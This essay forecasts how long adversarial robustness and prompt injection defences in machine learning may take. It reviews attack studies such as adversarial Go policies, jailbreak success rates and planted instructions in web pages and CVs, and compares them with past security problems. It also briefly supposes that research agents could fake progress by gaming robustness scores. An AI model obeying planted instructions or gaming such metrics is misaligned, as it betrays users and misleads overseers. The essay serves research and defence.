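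Open-weight models differ greatly in how well they resist attacks, even before anyone alters them. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that attacks spread over several turns of conversation succeeded between 26% and 93% of the time, depending on the model. Google's Gemma 3 did comparatively well, while Llama 3.3 and Qwen 3, whose developers had concentrated more on capability, did worse. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that a year later, open-weight models still came last in an independent comparison of leading models working as agents.

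Open-weight models limit what better safeguards on hosted models can achieve. In its 2025 report, the UK AI Security Institute put open-weight models four to eight months behind the best hosted ones in capability. A dangerous ability that first appears behind strong safeguards may therefore be available without them within a year. The institute still sees value in the delay, because governments and companies can use it to prepare. It has also seen early evidence that leaving certain material out of the training data can keep a model from learning some dangerous skills, but it is not yet clear how well this works in practice.

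## Whether more capable AI makes robustness easier

Developers have improved the safeguards of language models while also making the models far more capable, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in safeguards came from capability alone. If robustness comes with capability, its timeline follows that of AI progress in general, which has been fast. Otherwise, robustness needs its own forecast, because a date for very powerful AI is little help in predicting when such AI will be hard to fool.

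*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives arguments for both views. Today's systems may be vulnerable because they are less competent than they look. A classifier that mistakes a slightly altered image of a cat for an ostrich has probably not learned what cats look like, and a system that had learned this would not make the mistake. The opposing argument is that developers mostly improve average performance, while an attacker looks for the worst case. If making a system more robust also makes it less accurate, the most capable systems at any time may be among the easiest to exploit, because their developers were unwilling to give up accuracy.

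### Superhuman Go programs

The board game Go is a clean test because the best Go programs are far stronger than any human. It should also be an easy case for robustness, because an attacker can make only legal moves and a program that trains by playing against itself always faces an opponent trying to win.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent trained against a fixed copy of KataGo, whose neural network it could query but not inspect. With less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. The opponent plays Go badly enough that human amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game towards a kind of position that KataGo misjudges, and human experts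 have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

This was the second weakness the team found. Their first opponent was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead before moving. That opponent exploited a flaw in how KataGo decided to end the game. The researchers added a rule that removed the flaw, repeated the training and got an opponent that exploited the other weakness.

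More search makes KataGo stronger, but it only slowly reduced how often KataGo lost to the new opponent. The opponent won 95.7% of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which is enough to play much better than the best humans. It still won 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

Wang and colleagues had attacked a program that nobody had designed to be robust. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three ways to repair it. KataGo's developer had already trained the program on some games that began from positions showing the weakness, and the resulting version never lost to the original opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new opponent with 6% of the defended program's computing power, and it won 91% of games by exploiting a different weakness.

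For the second defence, the team spent nine rounds alternating between training an opponent and training KataGo to resist it. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender, still won 81% of games. The third defence used a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's original design caused the weakness, but a retrained opponent won 78% of games.

The nine rounds gave some protection. When KataGo examined eight times as many positions per move, the opponent that had won 81% of games won only 4%. But a different opponent, trained with about a quarter of KataGo's compute, still won 42% of games even when KataGo searched much more deeply. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the original one, so KataGo had trained on many examples without learning the general idea, which a beginner can learn from a simple explanation.

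These results rule out the simplest form of the first hypothesis, that a system much better than people at a task will also be robust at it. They are weaker evidence about general-purpose AI. Tseng and colleagues suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from training against copies of itself, which rarely play strangely. A language model learns from a far wider range of material, so it might avoid this weakness.

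### Larger language models

FAR.AI, which also took part in the Go research, has tested whether language models become more robust as they grow. For its first report on this, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), researchers trained models of different sizes to classify text, for example as spam or not spam, and then let an attacker add a short string to each text. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences between training runs could affect robustness more than doubling a model's size, and sometimes more than increasing it tenfold.

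*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the study, covers models with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters and adds a second, more modern family of models. On movie reviews, the main attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, one model was easier to fool than another despite having over 50 times as many parameters. When models had to judge which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

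Size helped more consistently when the models also had adversarial training. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds, so they learned more from each adversarial example. But each of their rounds took so much more computation that they used more in total to reach the same robustness. Size is therefore most useful when adversarial examples are scarce, as when people have to write them by hand.

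Real attackers also use methods that were not in the training data. Larger models were more robust than small ones when the attacker's string was moved from the end of the text to slightly before the end. No model was reliably robust when the string was moved to the beginning.

The results for another kind of new attack differ between the two versions of the study. In 2024 the researchers reported that training on a weak attack protected only larger models against a strong one. In the final version, small models gained more from such training than large ones. Such conclusions evidently depend on the details of the experiment, so extending them to today's much larger models is risky.

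Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing power an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. They compared three chat models from the same family:

| Parameters | Computing power for an expensive attack (trillion operations) | Computing power for a cheap attack (trillion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 8 |
| 3 billion | 174 | 13 |
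| 7 billion | 400 | 23 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed rose 20-fold for the more compute-intensive attack and 2.8-fold for the less intensive one. An attacker would choose the less intensive attack, which succeeded on 94% of requests to the largest model within ten attempts. The 20-fold figure also overstates the gain in robustness, because the attacker has to run the model many times, and a model with 14 times as many parameters takes about 14 times as much compute to run. Most of the increase would have occurred even if the larger model were no harder to fool.

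Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested one model after each stage of its training. The cheap attack succeeded on every request to the original model, and on 50% of requests after developers had trained it on examples of good answers. After two more stages meant to improve the model, the success rate rose to 90%. The model's size stayed the same throughout, so how developers train a model can matter more than its size, and later training can undo earlier gains.

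### Longer reasoning

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and developers can let them do so for longer. In January 2025, OpenAI researchers reported in *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) that longer reasoning could make models more robust without adversarial training for the tasks in question. They varied how long two early reasoning models worked on each problem and how much effort the attacker made. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. In another, web pages contained instructions meant to divert the model from a user's question. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate at a fixed level of effort fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

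This is the best evidence for the first hypothesis, because longer reasoning, unlike adversarial training, also improves ordinary performance, so developers would have a commercial reason to use it even if there were no attackers.

The gains were smaller in harder tests. Forty people tried to get one of the models to break its content rules, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels, about 16 at each of the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. On altered images, the longest reasoning reduced the attack's success rate only from 46% to 39%. When an automated attacker rephrased requests for harmful help, longer reasoning made little difference. Zaremba and colleagues think this was mainly because the rules were ambiguous. The attacker could often find a wording that the rules arguably allowed, and longer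 reasoning could not resolve the ambiguity.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar pattern in 12 open-weight models. They varied the limit on each model's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. As the limit increased, the share of instructions planted in its material that one model ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The planted instructions came from a fixed collection, so an attacker who adapted to the model would probably do better.

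Longer reasoning can also create a weakness if the attacker can read it. A model may repeat a secret in its reasoning even if it leaves the secret out of its answer. When Wu and colleagues counted failures in the reasoning, one model's resistance to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. They add that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants. Hiding the reasoning reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because some models use tools while they reason and may act on a planted instruction before they answer.

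*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) suggests why reasoning helped so much with text and so little with images. Reasoning may help a model resist an attack only if the model still understands the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions. The paper tested three related models that answer questions about pictures and had received no, moderate or extensive adversarial training. On altered pictures, their average scores were 1%, 20% and 62%, respectively.

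The team then told each model to ignore any text in the picture and repeated the attack. This warning made the model with extensive adversarial training much harder to attack. It made no clear difference to the model with moderate adversarial training, and the attack still succeeded on the model with none. In another test, longer reasoning gave a modern reasoning model little protection until the researchers made its image-processing component more robust.

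If McDonald and colleagues are right, more capable models benefit more from robustness training but still need it. This would also explain why size helped FAR.AI's models more reliably after adversarial training. A forecaster could then expect robustness to improve as AI advances, but only if developers keep working on it directly, and mostly in tasks with clear rules. Even these conditions may not be enough, since KataGo still lost in the Go experiments despite its great ability, precise goal and adversarial training.

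### AI as a robustness researcher

More capable AI could also bring robustness closer by doing the research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without human help, about 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Longer tasks still need more supervision. Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

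The average combines very different results for different kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved checking on a model's training but failed about 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs finished models. OpenAI did not measure robustness research separately, but much of that research consists of training many models and watching for problems. Agents could save most of the labour in a project like Debenedetti and colleagues' scaling study, but they would not reduce the computing power it needs.

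The agents are also expensive. Udinmwen puts the heaviest use at $23,000 per researcher per day. Few university groups could pay that, so the largest gains may go to the companies that build the models.

Using AI to find flaws is also promising. When Tseng and colleagues alternated between attacking and defending KataGo, the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as the defences. Training KataGo to resist any one known opponent took comparatively little, so a faster way of finding varied attacks would have let them train against many more. They name this as one of two main routes to a robust Go program. AI agents can already defeat some published image defences, as *AutoAdvExBench* showed in 2025.

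Automated research could also produce false progress faster. An agent told to raise a robust accuracy score might do so by gradient masking, which human researchers often did by accident. If agents proposed a thousand defences a year and only a few in a hundred worked, people would need much better tests to identify the ones that did.

Mathematical proof avoids this problem because a computer can check every step, and preparing proofs for checking now takes far less labour. 韩 (2026) reports in a Chinese newspaper article, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, that 15 people once needed six years to put the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major result in algebra, into a form a computer could check. In 2026 a team using AI did the same for that theorem and three others in about seven months.

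The Feit–Thompson theorem is one part of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of roughly 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents to write a complete computer-checked version, 43.1 million lines long, in 24 days. The project also exposed a problem in one published argument. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, avoids that problem by taking a different route. Nine days after releasing this proof, Axiom released a computer-checked version of a 7,500-page reference work on geometry, described in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*.

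Making proofs easier to produce could help where someone can state exactly what a system must do. Engineers could prove more properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as the monitor that controls an email agent's tools. They could also check the programs that certify image classifiers, since those programs can contain mistakes. But a proof can't make a vulnerable network robust. If a small change to a picture alters the network's answer, no valid proof can show that it doesn't.

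Axiom's agents also had a precise target, a theorem that mathematicians had stated decades earlier. Nobody has an equally precise statement of "this model never gives harmful help". Zaremba and colleagues compare the problem to a legal system, in which one group writes the law and judges apply it. Longer reasoning made their models better at applying the rules, but the study did not address how to write them.

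AI can help with that too, by drafting rules and looking for cases where they conflict. But the remaining disagreements are often about values. People have to decide which chemistry questions are too dangerous to answer, or how often an assistant should interrupt its user to ask for approval, and faster experiments will not settle either issue.

Such slow steps limit how much AI can speed up a whole project. Suppose a robustness project takes ten months, and AI makes eight months of the work ten times faster but can't speed up the other two. The project then takes 2.8 months, which is about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI could do the eight months of work instantly, the project would still take two months.

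### When attackers have the same tools

Attackers can use AI to search for flaws as well, so faster research doesn't necessarily make systems safer. Suppose a model has an undiscovered flaw. Its developer would take an average of *D* days to find and fix it, and attackers would take an average of *A* days to find it. If each side has a constant chance of finishing on any given day, the chance that the attackers finish first is

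*D*/(*D* + *A*)

Only the ratio of the two times matters. With made-up numbers, the effect of faster tools looks like this:

| Situation | Developer's average time | Attackers' average time | Chance that attackers are first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 20 days | 10 days | 67% |
| Both sides ten times faster | 2 days | 1 day | 67% |
| Developer ten times faster, attackers five times | 2 days | 2 days | 50% |
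| Attackers ten times faster, developer held up by a slow step | 6.5 days | 1 day | 87% |

In the last row, the developer originally spent five of the 20 days deciding how the model should behave. AI did not shorten that step, but it cut the other 15 days to one and a half. The developer now works three times as fast, but the attackers are more likely to finish first.

Howe and colleagues also measured how much computing power an attacker needed to succeed against their spam classifiers 2% of the time as the defender used more computing power for adversarial training. For every model size, when the defender doubled its computing power, the attacker needed less than double to keep the same success rate. If both sides doubled their computing power, attacks therefore succeeded more often.

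Larger models improved the defender's position, however. If that trend continued, attacking a large enough model would eventually take more computation than defending it. The defender also trains the model only once, whereas the attacker in this experiment had to search again for every email. But the defender's position was worse when the attacker used a method that had not appeared in training. The experiment covers only one kind of defence, so it can't show who will have the advantage when both sides use AI agents to invent new methods.

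A developer can also use its newest model to attack its own safeguards before anyone outside the company has access to that model. It can search for attacks with full access to the target model's parameters, which attackers on a hosted model lack. Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by several months, which is roughly the developer's lead over attackers who need a model without safeguards. The lead is useful only if the developer can fix what it finds within that time. It doesn't protect open-weight models that people have already downloaded, because attackers can keep searching those copies for weaknesses with every new tool.

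## How long earlier security problems took, and whether machine learning is comparable

Attackers and developers have competed over ordinary software for more than half a century, so computer security can supply a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate how a new case will go. Four security problems have reasonably clear histories: memory errors, SQL injection, weak ciphers and faults in operating-system kernels. For each, we can ask when someone first described the problem clearly, when someone first had a principled remedy (one that removes the cause instead of fixing flaws one at a time), and when most of the systems at risk used that remedy. The date of wide use is always partly a matter of judgment.

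### Memory errors

A program sets aside areas of memory called buffers to hold incoming data. If it copies in more than a buffer can hold, the extra data overwrites whatever comes next in memory, which may include the address of the next instruction to run. By choosing the extra data carefully, an attacker can make the computer run the attacker's code.

James P. Anderson described this attack in an October 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. BRG's *Nervous System* identifies the study as the first account in print. *Buffer Overflows and History* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) quotes the passage, in which a user of a shared computer overwrites part of the operating system with code that lets them "seize control of the machine".

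Some computers already had a remedy. The Burroughs B5000, from the early 1960s, marked memory as code or data, and its hardware would not execute data. Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965 for many users with conflicting interests, had similar protection. Karger and Schell (2002), in *Thirty Years Later*, found essentially no buffer overflows in the published security history of Multics. They give much of the credit to PL/I, the programming language its designers chose. In PL/I every piece of text has a maximum length, and the program automatically cuts off anything longer. In C, the language of many later systems, a piece of text continues until a zero byte, so the programmer has to remember to check its length.

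The industry then gave up most of this protection. According to The Morning Paper's *Buffer Overflows* (2015), makers of later computers let data areas hold executable code to improve performance. Karger and Schell add that developers wrongly thought security mattered less on small, single-user machines, and that these decisions caused trouble once the internet connected the machines.

In 1988 the Morris worm spread across the early internet, partly through a buffer overflow. In 1996 a hacker writing as Aleph One published a tutorial that showed how easy such attacks were. Adam Shostack believes that this openness led developers to build defences into compilers and operating systems, and that earlier secrecy had delayed them. A reader of his blog replied that the tutorial also set off a surge of attacks, which may have been the real reason for the defences. On either account, developers did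 not respond widely until about 25 years after Anderson described the attack.

Those defences made the errors harder to exploit but did not stop programmers from making them. Careful checking also missed some errors. The Morning Paper gives the example of lprm, a small printing program that still contained a buffer overflow after people had audited it for that kind of flaw.

A memory-safe language prevents most of these errors by keeping a program within its own buffers. Java has done this since the 1990s, but it can't replace C in the parts of an operating system that need close control of the hardware. Rust, first released in stable form in 2015, can be used in those parts. Google's Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code around 2019 and left the old code in place, according to Help Net Security's *The number of Android memory safety vulnerabilities has tumbled,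 and here’s why*.

Memory errors made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 and 24% in 2024. Google (2024) put the industry norm at 70%. In 2025 Android's share fell below 20% for the first time, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to a projected 36 in 2024 (Dark Reading, *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer*, 2024), so the share did not fall merely because other flaws multiplied.

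Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with about 1,000 for its C and C++ code. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw, which the team caught before release, in about five million lines. But even if there were nine more undiscovered flaws, Rust's rate would still be about 500 times lower.

Rust also saves the team time. Developers spend about 25% less time reviewing a Rust change than a C++ change, and they withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of similar size. Earlier protections had usually made software slower or more expensive, which helps explain why people dropped them.

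### SQL injection

Most websites keep their records in a database and retrieve them with commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database may run it, which may let the visitor read or change every record.

eWeek's *An Unpleasant Anniversary* (2009) traces the first public description to an article in the hacker magazine *Phrack* on Christmas Day 1998. The principled remedy is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, so the database never interprets the text as part of the command. MySQL, a popular database, added this feature in 2004, according to CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), an alert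 from the US cybersecurity agency and federal police. They note that others had been calling such flaws "unforgivable" since at least 2007.

The worst SQL injection attacks came after the remedy was available. In 2009 an IBM researcher told eWeek that criminals had only learned to exploit SQL injection broadly in the previous year or so. The Pwnie Awards, given annually by security researchers, recorded a wave of automated attacks that reportedly compromised more than half a million websites. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s.

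David C's December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, dates the peak of SQL injection to about 2010. A decade of breaches then led developers to adopt safer tools and default settings, and SQL injection is now rare in websites.

SQL injection is still common in other software. In 2023 criminals exploited it in a file-transfer program, and the attacks affected 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024). It also rose from third to second place in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), an annual ranking from a US nonprofit. The two accounts are compatible because, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), the ranking is based on 39,080 records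 of flaws in software of every kind, including obscure products whose developers never adopted the remedy. The list also links SQL injection to only four flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, compared with 14 for "use after free", a memory error in which a program goes on using memory it has already given back.

Some developers try to filter dangerous text out of user input instead of using parameterised queries. CISA and the FBI advise against relying on these filters because they are brittle and attackers can often get round them.

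### Weak ciphers

For centuries, people judged a cipher mainly by whether anyone had managed to break it. In 1949 the mathematician Claude Shannon published a theory that defined what a cipher should achieve. A cipher has perfect secrecy if an eavesdropper who sees the encrypted message *c* learns nothing about the original message *m*:

P(*m* | *c*) = P(*m*)

Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires a secret key that is, roughly, at least as long as the message. Such keys are impractical for most uses, so designers of modern ciphers accept a weaker goal, that nobody should have a method of breaking the cipher much faster than trying every key.

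The US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Its 56-bit keys allow about 7 × 10¹⁶ possibilities, which critics said from the start was too few. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days by trying keys one after another. The design itself had held up well, since trying every key was still the most practical attack after two decades of study.

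The government had already begun to look for a successor, and in 1997 NIST invited cryptographers anywhere to submit designs. It accepted 15 candidates, and for the next few years the competing teams and other experts tried to break them, knowing exactly how each one worked. This was a large adaptive evaluation by people with a strong motive to succeed. NIST chose a Belgian design in 2000 and published it as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. Intel began building AES instructions into ordinary processors in 2010, a reasonable date for the wide adoption of AES.

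### Faults in operating-system kernels

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so one fault in it can undermine everything else on the computer. Formal verification addresses this with a computer-checked proof that the kernel's code does what its specification requires.

Researchers first seriously attempted to prove an operating system kernel secure in the late 1970s. A team at UCLA spent five person-years on a secure version of Unix and finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. To make the proofs feasible, the team had to simplify the kernel, which made it run about ten times slower.

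In *seL4* (2009), Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues report what they believe is the first such proof for a general-purpose kernel. Their kernel, seL4, has 8,700 lines of C and runs about as fast as comparable kernels without a proof. Designing and writing it took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including 11 for seL4 itself and the rest for tools and methods that later projects could reuse. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the whole project at about 25 person-years and the proof at 200,000 lines.

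Testing and early use of the C code had revealed 16 bugs, and verification revealed another 144. Many were simple typing mistakes, though some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The proof shows that no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel or take control of it through a buffer overflow. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and it leaves out 1,200 lines of start-up and assembly code. It also can't show that the specification is what users need, and Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could describe the kernel as having precisely the same bugs as its specification.

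Few other kernels have a comparable proof, and the effort required is an obvious reason. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar new kernel would need about six person-years of proof work. At the same rate per line, the five million lines of Rust in Android would take about 3,400 person-years, and probably more, because parts of a large system interact. AI is now quickly reducing the effort required. Proofs also need repair when the code changes. When the team altered less than 5% of seL4's code in a way that affected many other parts, repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

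### The intervals compared

The table compares the four histories. The interval for ciphers starts at Shannon's definition because people had known for centuries that ciphers could fail. Memory errors have two rows because the interval depends heavily on what counts as the remedy.

| Problem | Clear description | Principled remedy | Wide use | Years to remedy | Years from remedy to wide use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
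| Memory errors, if Multics counts as the remedy | 1972 | 1960s | 2025, in Android | 0 | more than 50 |
| Memory errors, if Rust counts as the remedy | 1972 | 2015 | 2025, in Android | 43 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 1998 | 2004 | about 2020, in websites | 6 | about 16 |
| Weak ciphers | 1949 | 2001 | about 2010 | 52 | about 9 |
| Kernel faults | late 1970s | 2009 | not yet | about 30 | 17 so far |

Some of these dates are debatable. Several other databases had parameterised queries before MySQL did, and the wait after Shannon shortens to 28 years if DES counts as an adequate cipher for its time. Android is well ahead of the rest of the industry in reducing memory errors.

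Still, in every row the people at risk waited about a decade or longer after someone had found a remedy. Knowing about the remedy was rarely enough to make companies adopt it. The companies that would have had to pay for safer software were often not the ones that suffered from attacks, and CISA and the FBI complain that customers still bear the consequences. Companies acted when attacks became too damaging to ignore, as with SQL injection, or when the safer method also became cheaper, as with Rust.

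The remedies that worked also changed the design of the system. In 1972, Anderson's panel wrote that patching known faults in existing computers was futile without a better technical foundation. Programmers patched buffer overflows for decades afterwards, but the number of memory-safety flaws in Android fell after its team changed the programming language it used for new code. Ordinary precautions were still useful during the change. Another layer of protection would have kept attackers from exploiting the one Rust flaw that the Android team found.

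Machine learning has no remedy of this kind for unrestricted inputs. Certificates cover only very small changes to an input, and adversarial training still leaves more than a quarter of CIFAR-10 images open to attack. If the older problems are a fair guide, most of the wait may still be ahead.

### Whether cryptography is a fair comparison

Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, a talk from 2021, asked whether robustness research was where cryptography had been in the 1990s, and answered "maybe not". One reason was the difference in the odds of a successful attack that each field tolerates. Carlini credits these figures to Evans, another security researcher:

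| Field | Odds that researchers tolerate | Odds at which they call a defence broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸, or one in 3 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³², or one in 4 billion | 2⁻²⁰, or one in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or one in two | 2⁰, or every time |

An attacker who made a billion independent attempts would have essentially no chance against the cipher and about a 21% chance against the computer system. The attacker would need two attempts on average to succeed against the machine learning model.

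The best results have improved since 2021. Attacks on the record CIFAR-10 model succeed about 26% of the time, or roughly 2⁻². For prompt injection, 0.2% of single attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded, or about 2⁻⁹. Lowering that rate to the 2⁻³² of computer systems would mean halving it another 23 times. The rate fell from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 0.2% for Opus 5, which is 1.3 halvings. It would take about 17 more improvements of that size to reach 2⁻³², or about six years at three improvements a year.

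That is much too optimistic as a forecast, because the two kinds of odds measure different things. For a cipher, the figure is the chance of guessing a secret key in one try, and an attacker learns almost nothing from a wrong guess. The figure for Opus 5 is an average over a particular set of attacks, and an attacker who finds one that works can usually use it again. A better attack could undo several of those halvings at once.

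Carlini also claimed that robustness research resembles cryptography before Shannon. He illustrated this with altered pictures and their measured distances from an original. Most threat models for images limit this distance, but it is a poor measure of whether a picture still shows the same thing. The comparison fits language models even better, because nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer.

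If Carlini is right, machine learning doesn't yet have an equivalent of Shannon's 1949 definition of secrecy, so a forecaster can't start counting the years. Even after a good definition, practical success could take a long time. A widely trusted public cipher came a generation after Shannon's work.

People trust AES, although nobody has proved it secure, because skilled attackers have tried hard to break it in public and everyone agrees on what breaking it would mean. Machine learning could in principle earn trust the same way, without a complete theory of robustness, for a narrow task with a clear definition of failure, such as never sending a password to an outside address.

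The comparison with cryptography fails altogether for distribution shift, the last of Carlini's reasons. A cipher protects unusual messages as well as ordinary ones, but an image classifier can fail on photographs that nobody has tampered with. Cryptographers never had to solve that problem, so their history can't help us estimate how long a solution will take.

### Whether prompt injection is like SQL injection

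SQL injection looks like a closer and more hopeful precedent, since in both cases an attacker gets a computer to treat data as an instruction. But David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, considers the comparison dangerous.

In the post's example, a recruiter asks a language model whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate adds hidden text to their CV, instructing the model to approve it for interview. On the surface, this resembles typing SQL into a website's form.

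Parameterised queries work because a database has separate procedures for carrying out commands and for storing or comparing text. Whatever the visitor types, the database handles it as text. Remedies for buffer overflows also depend on a difference between code and data that the hardware can enforce. A language model, by contrast, has only one procedure, which is to predict the next token from all the tokens so far. The recruiter's request and the candidate's CV go into the same prediction, and no step treats them as different kinds of thing.

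Developers can train a model to prioritize the user's instructions, mark untrusted text or try to detect attacks. David C expects these methods to make attacks less likely, but they add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. Filters for known phrases are especially weak because attackers can reword an instruction endlessly, much as they got round filters for SQL injection. The post concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one for SQL injection. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency warns LLMs will always be vulnerable to prompt injection* (2025) notes that some independent researchers and AI companies have said much the same.

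David C prefers to compare a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into misusing them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so its users should assume that it will sometimes obey the wrong person, and they should limit what it can do. If they can't tolerate the remaining risk, they may need to use something other than a language model.

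This is a strong argument against expecting better training alone to end prompt injection, but it is about current language models. It doesn't rule out a capable model with a real separation between instructions and data. Whether one can be built is still an open research question, and it would be the kind of design change that ended earlier classes of flaw.

Even then, the separation might solve less than it did for databases. A website never needs to run a visitor's name as a command, but an email assistant often has to act on what a message asks. If a colleague proposes a new meeting time, for example, the user may want the assistant to update the calendar. The assistant has to decide which requests the user would approve of, and labeling the whole message as data doesn't settle that.

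### Other differences

Klein and colleagues could prove seL4 correct because they could write a complete specification of what it was supposed to do, which nobody can do for a task like recognising a cat. Their specification is about a third as long as the C code and describes the effect of every request a program can make.

A flaw in conventional software also has a location in the code. In one of seL4's bugs, the programmer had compared a value with the wrong constant, and the fix changed one line. A neural network has no such line, because its answer depends on millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted together. The developer has to train it further and then find out what else has changed. KataGo's developer removed one weakness this way, and researchers soon found another.

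Frequent replacement of models also makes lasting assurance harder. The maintainers of seL4 can keep most of their proof when they make a small change, but evidence about one language model, whether from tests or proofs, applies only partly to a successor with entirely different parameters.

Other differences favour machine learning, particularly once a remedy is found. SQL injection persisted because thousands of software makers each had to correct their own programs and persuade customers to install the updates. A few companies run most of the leading language models on their own computers, so each can protect all its users at once by updating a single model. Such an update doesn't help people who use open-weight models they have already downloaded.

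Old code also delays the remedy for conventional software. Android still contains C and C++ code that its developers wrote before adopting Rust, and Vander Stoep expects both older languages to persist. But AI companies replace their main models every few months, so a better training method could reach nearly all their users within a year. If the remedy required a new type of model, the companies would first have to make it as capable as existing ones, which could take much longer.

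AI companies also have more money and more reason to act than the US Air Force did in August 1976, when it ended its computer security research, including a project to rebuild Multics around a kernel that people could verify. Karger and Schell say the work was going well and was cheap by military standards. AI companies spend vastly more on their models, and fear of prompt injection limits what customers will let an agent do. But growth in the industry doesn't automatically bring progress on robustness, as the stalled CIFAR-10 record shows.

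Researchers have published attacks on machine learning openly from the start. If Shostack is right that secrecy delayed the response to buffer overflows, machine learning should avoid that delay.

### What range of durations the comparison supports

The differences that favour machine learning mostly affect how quickly a remedy would spread, and have much less bearing on how long it will take to find one. The table below therefore uses only the time it took to find remedies for earlier security problems. It counts forward from 2013 for adversarial examples in images and from 2022 for prompt injection, which got its name that year.

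| History used as a guide | Years to remedy | Remedy for adversarial images | Remedy for prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 6 | 2019 | 2028 |
| Kernel faults | about 30 | about 2043 | about 2052 |
| Memory errors, counting Rust | 43 | 2056 | 2065 |
| Weak ciphers | 52 | 2065 | 2074 |

SQL injection was too optimistic a guide for images, because the first date for images has already passed without a remedy. It may be too optimistic for prompt injection as well, if David C is right about why parameterised queries worked. The row for ciphers may also be too optimistic, because it depends on the assumption that in 2013 or 2022 researchers already had a definition as good as Shannon's.

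For models that companies host themselves, it seems plausible that wide adoption would then take another one or two years. For open-weight models and older software with AI built into it, the nine to 16 years that AES and parameterised queries needed may be a better guide. Together these figures support a range from a few years to about six decades from now. AI research agents, which had no equivalent in the earlier cases, could shorten all of these intervals.

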